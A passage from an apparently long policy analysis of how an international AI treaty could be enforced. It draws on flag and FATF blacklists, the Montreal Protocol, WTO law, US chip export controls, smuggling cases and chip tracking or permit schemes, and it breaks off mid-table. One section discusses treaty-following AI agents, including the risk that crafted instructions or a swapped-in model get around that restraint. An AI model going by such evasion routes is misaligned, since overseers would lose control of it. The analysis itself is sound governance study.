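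Ships face a similar system when they enter port. The Paris MoU, an agreement among mostly European maritime authorities, coordinates inspections and ranks flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts ten flags on the black list. Over three years, 138 inspections of ships under Cameroon's flag led to 44 detentions, while 299 inspections of ships under the Cayman Islands' flag led to none. A flag's rank affects how risky inspectors consider its ships, so shipowners lose time and money if they use a badly ranked flag. This helps explain why the big open registries became stricter.

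Some owners respond by flying false flags. The UN's shipping agency has identified 587 ships that do this, according to *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). Force has had some effect on tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions. *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (FleetLeaks, 2026) cites a count by the think tank CREA that the number of these tankers flying false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026, after European states began detaining them. But more of the sanctioned ships have moved to Russia's own registry. An AI company under similar pressure could lie about where it trained a model, or move to a country too powerful for others to bar.

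### What a financial blacklist costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, evaluates countries' rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a grey list of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses, and a black list of countries that have not cooperated. In October 2026 the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

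Grey-listing works because banks abroad face extra checks, and possibly fines, if they deal with customers in a listed country, so some of them stop even though the listing doesn't ban it. Governments therefore don't need to agree on a penalty each time. Insurers and large corporate customers might similarly avoid uncertified AI models if the use of those models exposed them to lawsuits.

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country:

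| Study | Data | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency markets | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Collin and colleagues (2016), as both of these works report | Monthly international payments, 2004–2014 | The country receives 7–10% fewer payments |

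For a country that produces $100 billion a year ($25 billion a quarter), the newer estimate is a fall in inflows of $325–650 million a quarter, and the older one is a fall of $1.9 billion. The newer figure is lower partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself, after banks had already reacted to the evaluation that led to it. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. These estimates measure lost inflows rather than lost income, although a country that depends on foreign capital will feel the loss.

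Only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A penalty that outlasts the listing deters countries from failing, but it also reduces what they gain by reforming.

Governments do respond to being put on the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list in October 2026 after strengthening their rules against money laundering and terrorist financing (Prickett, 2026, *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC*). Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. An AI regime could have the same problem, with every country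 passing the right laws while dangerous training continues.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known use of trade bars in a treaty is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental agreement to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers once used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The protocol took effect in 1989 and required its parties to halve CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a near-total ban, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing ones.

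From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. These bans did not apply to a non-party that showed it was obeying the protocol's limits.

The threat was believable because carrying it out also served the parties' interests. Manufacturers in countries that had banned CFCs did not want to compete with cheaper refrigerators from countries that had not. Negotiators also avoided starting small by requiring ratification by at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, before the protocol could take effect. An outsider therefore faced losing most of the market from the first day.

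Trade restrictions alone did not bring the largest developing countries, China and India, into the Montreal Protocol. Both refused to join without help paying for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every UN member has joined the protocol.

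The circumstances were unusually favourable. A few companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling substitutes. The United States also stood to gain so much from preventing skin cancer that cutting its own CFC use made sense even if others did less. Frontier AI also has few developers, but none of them has a safer product that does everything the restricted one does.

### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

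About 25 years after governments signed the protocol, somebody began making CFC-11 again, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam. By 2010 countries had reported that production was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, probably from a source in eastern Asia.

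The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of how wind carries the gas, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. These emissions accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Much of the world had no stations close enough to locate the rest.

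China inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted offenders. In 2021 two more papers in *Nature* reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their earlier level, and that emissions from eastern China had also fallen sharply. The other parties imposed no trade penalties. Publicity and China's own police were enough, because its government had accepted money from the fund to close its CFC industry and had little to gain from protecting small foam makers.

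This case is encouraging, but the government involved wanted to comply and had lost control of some companies. It is weaker evidence about governments that order the breach themselves. Scientists also took about five years to notice the rise and another year to trace it, which is discouraging for AI. They succeeded because CFC-11 drifts across borders, where other countries can measure it without permission, but AI training runs release no comparable gas.

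### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler trade penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would each put a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. Customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon went into each product. No group of countries has set up such a club. (The G7 launched something it calls a Climate Club in 2022, but without the tariff.)

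Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, each of which joins the club only if it does better as a member. Without a tariff on non-members, no club that made significant cuts in emissions survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff could not bring in every region, because joining had become much more expensive than paying the tariff. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that more demanding treaties need stronger enforcement.

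In this model, small tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers. Members therefore have no reason to avoid punishing outsiders. This depends on outsiders not retaliating with their own tariffs, and Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid such retaliation.

A general tariff would put pressure on any country that trades with members, including some that the bars on AI trade proposed by Trager and colleagues would hardly affect. Suppose a country exports $50 billion of goods and services a year to members, but only $1 billion of that is AI. Losing every AI sale would cost its exporters $1 billion, while a 3% tariff on everything would cost them up to $1.5 billion. The bar would work better against a regulatory haven that depends on AI exports. The tariff would also be harder to defend, because it would punish farmers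 and clothing workers for their government's AI policy.

### Peaceful technology in exchange for restraint

States accept penalties more readily when joining a treaty also benefits them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) rewarded states for forgoing nuclear weapons. Its Article IV promised them access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses, such as generating electricity, making medical isotopes and preserving food with radiation. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), 191 states have joined, and a state that breaks the treaty can lose this access.

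Stauffacher (2026) proposes a similar bargain for AI in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*. A binding treaty would cover only extreme risks from the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP and far more capable than earlier ones. In return, poorer countries would get help adapting open models to local languages and needs, sharing regional computing centres, and using open models that development banks help to pay for. He warns that many developing countries think rich ones never fully delivered on Article IV, so a vague promise would not persuade them again.

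Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that would monitor safety rules and share benefits. Only countries that the agency certified could import the most advanced chips. He expects building such institutions could take years or decades.

Not every benefit gives a state a reason to join:

| Offer | Can the giver take it back? | Would an outsider get it anyway? |
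|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model over the internet | Yes, at once | No, unless someone resells it |
| Chips in the member's own country | Not easily, though it can stop further deliveries | No, apart from smuggled chips |
| Open-weight models | No | Yes |
| Money and training for regulators | It can stop future payments | No |

Stauffacher's free models would help poor countries, but they would help non-members as much as members. To reward membership, donors would have to limit something else to members, such as the regional computing centres. Nuclear suppliers did not keep the NPT's benefits for its members. India never joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted it from their export rules. This gave India much of what the treaty offered its members.

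### Promises that come due after the restraint

A state that gives up a weapon first and collects its reward later has to trust the other side. Governments have good reasons to doubt such promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. (Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have been practical.)

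North Korea also made a deal in 1994. It froze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear power reactors, which an American-led group was to build by about 2003. The work fell years behind, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Each side could point to the other's broken promise. The deal collapsed, and the group never finished the reactors.

Such doubt would weaken an AI bargain. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, when both states put the harm from catastrophe at 2, the laggard paused once the winner's advantage fell below about 0.66. Suppose the leader promises to share enough to lower that advantage from 1 to 0.5, and the laggard believes the promise with probability r. The laggard then expects the winner's advantage to be 1 − 0.5r, so it will pause only if r is above about 0.68. This fairly generous offer would therefore fail if the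 laggard thought the leader was as likely to break the promise as to keep it.

States can reduce the risk by making the exchange in smaller steps. If a state gives up 12 units before receiving anything, it can lose all 12. If it gives up 3 at a time and waits to receive something in return after each step, it never has more than 3 at stake. The Multilateral Fund worked somewhat like this in China, where it paid in instalments as the country closed its CFC plants.

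A step-by-step deal works less well when one of the steps changes who holds power. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would come due after the leader had built it, when the leader might no longer need anyone's cooperation. Members could demand something in advance, such as chips on their own soil or shares in the leading companies. Chips would be harder to take back than shares, but they would also shorten the breakout time of any member that later decided to break the agreement. Access over the internet would be the safest thing for the leader to offer, but also the easiest for it to cut off.

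### Software has no customs post

A ship must enter a port and a plane must land, but a user can download an AI model at home. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export rules would have to evolve. How much members could enforce depends on what they try to bar. The Montreal parties faced a similar range of products:

| What members might bar | Could officials check? | Closest case under the Montreal Protocol |
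|---|---|---|
| Paid AI services from an uncertified country | Mostly, through payments and company accounts | CFCs themselves |
| Products with a foreign model inside, such as a car | Often, if sellers must document their software | Refrigerators containing CFCs |
| Goods that a company designed with a foreign model's help, such as a medicine | Hardly ever | Circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with CFCs |

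The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered barring goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on every product with uncertified AI anywhere in its supply chain would face the same difficulty. A finished medicine, for example, carries no trace of a model used to help design it.

Even a partly enforced ban could hurt AI companies in havens. If a company earns 80% of its revenue from businesses in member countries, and those businesses obey the law, it would lose most of its income even if every private user ignored the ban. The ban would make staying out expensive, but it would not keep dangerous models out of member countries, since criminals would be willing to use uncertified ones. It would also put little pressure on a government that trains models for its own use and has no sales to lose. The EU's AI Act, which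 also relies on access to a market, has the same gap.

### Would trade law allow it?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally requires its members to treat one another's products alike, so a bar on some countries' AI needs a legal excuse. Trager and colleagues argue that several exist. Trade agreements allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, as well as measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security. (They also note that lawyers disagree about how far trade law covers AI at all.)

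WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bars would probably pass this test if they effectively reduced risk. That condition may be hard to meet if anyone can download the forbidden software.

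The WTO's rulings on a United States shrimp ban suggest how it might judge trade restrictions in an AI regime. The United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it insisted on essentially its own methods and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then made the rules more flexible and offered to negotiate with the others, and in 2001 the judges accepted the revised ban. Certifying countries is therefore not illegal in itself, but an AI regime would be safer from legal challenge if it accepted different laws that achieved the same result. It could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that follow the rules, which would make it harder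 to call the restrictions a punishment for not signing.

No government has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions at the WTO, probably because almost every possible complainant had joined the protocol. An AI agreement with fewer members would leave more countries with a reason to sue. But a ruling might not settle the dispute. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing. Members may worry more about retaliation by a trading partner than about a lawsuit.

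### A safety club or a cartel

Poorer states may suspect that safety is an excuse for protectionism. A ban on uncertified AI would protect companies in certified countries from cheap competitors, and the countries that could most easily meet the standards already lead the industry. Stauffacher warns that most nations will reject a binding treaty if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Belfield's plan could add to the suspicion, because he also explores concentrating frontier training in a project led by the United States and its allies.

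The financial blacklist gives this complaint some support. Lagarda and Verastegui found that grey-listing reduced inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies. The FATF failed the United States on the transparency of company ownership in 2016 but has never grey-listed it, although a single failing grade is not enough for a listing under the FATF's rules. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance, where they pass laws to satisfy evaluators and bear economic costs.

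Practical help can make the standards easier to meet. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan's aviation system, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to offer similar help.

Control over the rules will be harder to share. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, because those states might otherwise stay away. The Multilateral Fund's executive committee instead has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. Rich countries could accept this because they were sharing control of a budget. An equal vote over which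 AI models their own companies may train would be a much larger concession.

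## Can control over chips enforce an AI treaty?

The chips used to train AI models are easier to control than the models themselves, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, while a model can be sent across a border in seconds. Governments with authority over those companies could refuse chips to a state that breaks an AI treaty or stays out of it. No AI treaty in force provides for this. But the United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022 for its own reasons, so there are four years of evidence on how well such a penalty works.

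### Why a few suppliers matter

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced ones produced outside China. Its most advanced factories use machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

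A customer that loses one of these suppliers cannot easily find another. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, and he thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, which makes its users easier to identify. A treaty could therefore restrict the supply of chips with the cooperation of about five governments, even if many others stayed out.

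### What export controls can deny

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the American licences. Its rules also cover many foreign-made goods. For example, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may need an American licence because the factory uses American technology.

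| What suppliers can deny | When the target feels it | US controls on China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote computing | At once, when a data centre closes the account | Licence rule in force since November 2026 |
| Chips | Over months and years, as rivals add chips | In force, strictest for the newest chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | Over years, through lower output and older designs | In force, with tighter limits before Congress |
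| Repair | Gradually, as machines wear out | In force for advanced chip factories, with gaps |

These controls have varied in strictness. In January 2026, BIS moved the Nvidia H200 and similar chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. American rules stop US companies from supporting China's advanced chip factories, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains, but foreign companies can still service some of the machines there. Data centres that already hold restricted chips may keep using and servicing them until further notice, under guidance described by Holland & Knight (2026).

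A state that is denied new chips still has its old ones. Suppose it has a million H100s when its supply stops, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years it still has 590,000. A rival that started with the same number and doubled its stock every year would have 32 million, so the state could no longer compete at the frontier. But its old chips, running at 40% of full speed, could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. Denying chips therefore works better as a penalty for a state that wants to keep up than as a way to stop a single forbidden training run.

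### The rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid the import problem by renting chips in another country. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

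The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would take about three years to complete a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too slow to be useful. But they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in 38 days. A treaty with that limit would need a much lower threshold.

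Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. American-owned data centres in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the company told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*,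 2026).

The forecast for Moonshot comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of remote access. Moonshot's rival Z.AI fell behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. One source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could delay Z.AI's model further, into early 2027 or later. If the Moonshot forecast is right, losing remote access would delay a leading Chinese developer by about six months per generation. Under a treaty, that delay could give other states more time to respond to a breach.

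### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The text that negotiators released on 8 December 2026 contains three chip bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act covers sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, the Chip Security Act smuggling, and the MATCH Act chipmaking equipment. Under the package, the US would also press allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese chip factories. Neither chamber had passed the final text by 9 December.

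Two other bills have passed one chamber each. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would put controls on rented chips into law instead of leaving them to regulators. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Rewards could help enforce a treaty too, since informants exposed Libya's nuclear purchases when inspections had not.

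### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached Chinese companies, because the evidence is weak. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

Court cases give firmer figures for single schemes, though only for those investigators found. In March 2026, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that one case that month involved three defendants and $2.5 billion of chips. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000,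 that sum would buy about 62,000 chips. These are allegations until a court rules on them.

Some chips may have reached Chinese companies through a gap in the rules rather than through smuggling. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, its predecessor's worldwide licensing system. This left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence (Quartz, 2026). BIS says its licence requirement had applied since 2023, but it issued guidance saying so only a year after the announcement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips buyers obtained in the meantime.

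Leaked chips may have helped train one of the best open-weight models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Moonshot did not respond and that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Huang has since told Congress that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll.

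Enforcing a treaty would require much tighter chip controls than staying ahead of a rival does. Losing 140,000 chips in a year is a minor problem if the United States only wants more computing power than China. But if a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, 140,000 H100s in one place could complete a forbidden run in about three weeks.

### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

Western governments restricted technology exports in a similar way during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' agreement. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not fine anyone, so each member enforced the lists through its own laws.

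In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, which make submarines harder to find. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, and the companies misled their governments about what the machines could do. The first four machines reportedly sold for about $17 million, while Americans estimated that restoring the US Navy's advantage would cost billions.

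An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale told CoCom about it in December 1985, more than two years after the first machines arrived. Japanese officials at first accepted the companies' denials, and the affair became public only in 1987. The chairman and president of Toshiba, the exporter's parent company, resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from selling to communist countries for a year and toughened its export law. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

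The affair supports the case for whistleblower rewards and shows that a committee without powers of its own can rely on a member with a large market to enforce its rules. But it was the sellers who were punished, and the Soviet Union kept the machines. (How much the machines mattered is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before they arrived.) A state that obtained forbidden AI chips might also keep them, or finish training a model before anyone punished the supplier.

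CoCom's members also shared an enemy, which made them more willing to give up sales. The group dissolved in 1994, after the Cold War. A chip embargo under an AI treaty might have to target a state that some suppliers regard as a valuable customer. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more to lose in China today than most CoCom members had in the Soviet Union.

### Could China make its own chips?

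China has about a tenth of the AI computing power added since 2022, and Huawei is its leading designer of AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C's rated speed is about 80% of an H100's, so the planned output was equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s, less than 3% of the world capacity that Stanford HAI counted.

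Huawei's past output also makes China seem more self-sufficient than it is. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC-made chip components despite the controls. Chinese factories still lack EUV machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

The gap in computing capacity between China and the US remains large in individual data centres. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

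China can narrow the gap in other ways. The Business Times reported Z.AI's claim that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three times as large. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. An embargo would therefore probably hurt China for several years, but a treaty meant to last decades could not rely on one.

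### Chips that report where they are

Some proposals would build enforcement into the chips. The simplest is location checking, in which a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 5 milliseconds must come from a chip within 750 km of the server. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away.

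The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose audits or companies' own statements instead of location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's March 2026 version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and called for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

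The technology for tracking chips seems close to ready. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional location software. Nvidia's industry association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that tracking could give hackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill to require tracking, argues that it would let the United States approve more exports safely.

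A location check could help inspectors confirm that chips had stayed in a declared data centre. Even a perfect check would not show what a chip was computing or who was renting it, so inspectors would need other methods to detect a forbidden run inside the data centre.

### Chips that need permission

A stricter design would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital permit. If a state broke the treaty, an international body could refuse to renew its permits and so disable chips already in the country, which export controls cannot do.

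How soon a state must stop training after losing its right to renew chip permits depends on how long the permits last. Suppose they last 30 days and the state loses that right halfway through. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that needed 116 days on 10,000 chips would stop about 15 days later. On 100,000 chips the run would take less than 12 days, so the state could finish before the permits expired, even if it started the run that day. Shorter permits would prevent this but would also make a technical fault or a political quarrel more disruptive.

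Nobody has built a system of this kind that rival governments trust. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial security features would often be too weak, because chipmakers rush to release new products and design for less determined attackers. States might also fear hidden weaknesses in a rival's design. One solution is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. By Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, this could raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

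Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state has secretly altered n devices and inspectors test a share p of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each device has a 0.1% chance of being tested, the chance of testing at least one altered device is about 10% when there are 100 of them, 63% when there are 1,000 and over 99.99% when there are 10,000. Sampling would therefore work well against training a large model on altered chips, provided the tests recognise the alteration. It would work badly against theft, because a thief may need only one altered device to copy a model out of the system.

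Companies have already produced roughly 20 million AI chips without such controls. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register these chips and search for hidden ones, so even with the new hardware, enforcement would still depend on inspectors and intelligence services for years.

Deciding who should control the permits may be harder than the engineering. If the United States could switch off a Brazilian hospital's computers during a trade dispute, Brazil would have good reason to buy Chinese chips. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several parties to approve any change in the rules, which would protect buyers. But if the accused state or its ally were one of those parties, it could block the penalty.

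### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building compliance into the AI system instead of the chip. A treaty-following agent would carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. For example, if an official told it to plan a cyberattack on another country's power grid and the treaty forbade such attacks, it would decline.

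Training AI agents to follow the treaty could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. Inspectors who had confirmed that a ministry's agents followed the treaty would not have to read every instruction the ministry gave the agents. The agents would also apply the treaty as they acted, while a court or council might take months. AI companies already train models to follow written principles.

The article presents the idea as a proposal that still faces technical, legal and political obstacles. A treaty's wording may be vague, and an agent might misread it or exploit a loophole. Developers would also have to make sure that clever instructions could not get an agent to violate the treaty. The article covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later.

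The most serious difficulty is that a government that wanted to break the treaty could run a different model, perhaps an open-weight one without the restraint. Other states would have to verify that its chips ran only approved models, which again raises the problem of access to data centres. Treaty-following agents would be more useful against a breach that one ministry or general attempted without the government's approval, because replacing the agents would take time and might alert colleagues.

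### Who can be punished this way

States that supply chips can use chip controls to enforce a treaty on other states, but not on themselves. A treaty enforced only through chip supply would therefore constrain the United States, its most capable member, the least, because the United States could break the treaty and still have Nvidia's chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American companies, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch company ASML needs American components.

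The controls also serve purposes other than safety. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of a wider effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing needed for frontier AI. BIS (2026) justified the November rule on national security grounds and promised to promote worldwide use of American technology.

If China cannot buy the best chips even when it honours a treaty, threatening to withhold them would do little to deter a secret breach. The threat would add almost nothing to S, the cheater's loss from a penalty in the condition for a secret breach. The United States would have to sell China more chips in return for compliance before it could threaten to stop. Those sales would also increase China's stock of chips, so the United States might want verification first.

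A government can also trade its controls away. In November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In exchange, China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The deal may have been sensible trade policy, but a treaty partner would want assurance that a penalty for dangerous AI could not be dropped to settle a trade dispute. The deal also shows that a state cut off from chips may have something to withhold in return.

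Finally, denying a state chips gives it a stronger reason to make its own. According to Techkoll, Huang argues that China should be able to buy older generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and China's campaign for self-sufficiency began years before the 2022 controls. But restrictions do guarantee Huawei some customers that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. An embargo removes four-fifths of a state's growth in computing if the state buys 80% of its new chips abroad, but only a fifth once it makes 80% at home.

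## What can be done when a state is caught and does not stop?

A state that has lost its supply of chips may continue the breach with those it already owns. Other governments must then accept this or respond more harshly. Treaty bodies usually begin with criticism and the loss of membership rights, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did with Syria. The later steps are referral to the UN Security Council, sanctions (bans on trade, payments or travel), sabotage and open force. No AI treaty in force provides for any of these steps, so most of the evidence comes from cases involving nuclear weapons.

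### What a state may lawfully do alone

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test requires a threat so immediate that there is no time to deliberate. It dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Few lawyers would accept self-defence against a weapon that another state might finish in several years.

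A state may respond with unfriendly but lawful acts short of force, such as ending aid or expelling diplomats. If the other state has broken a duty owed to it, it may also take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own duties to that state. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance.

| Response | Party that breaks an AI treaty | Non-party |
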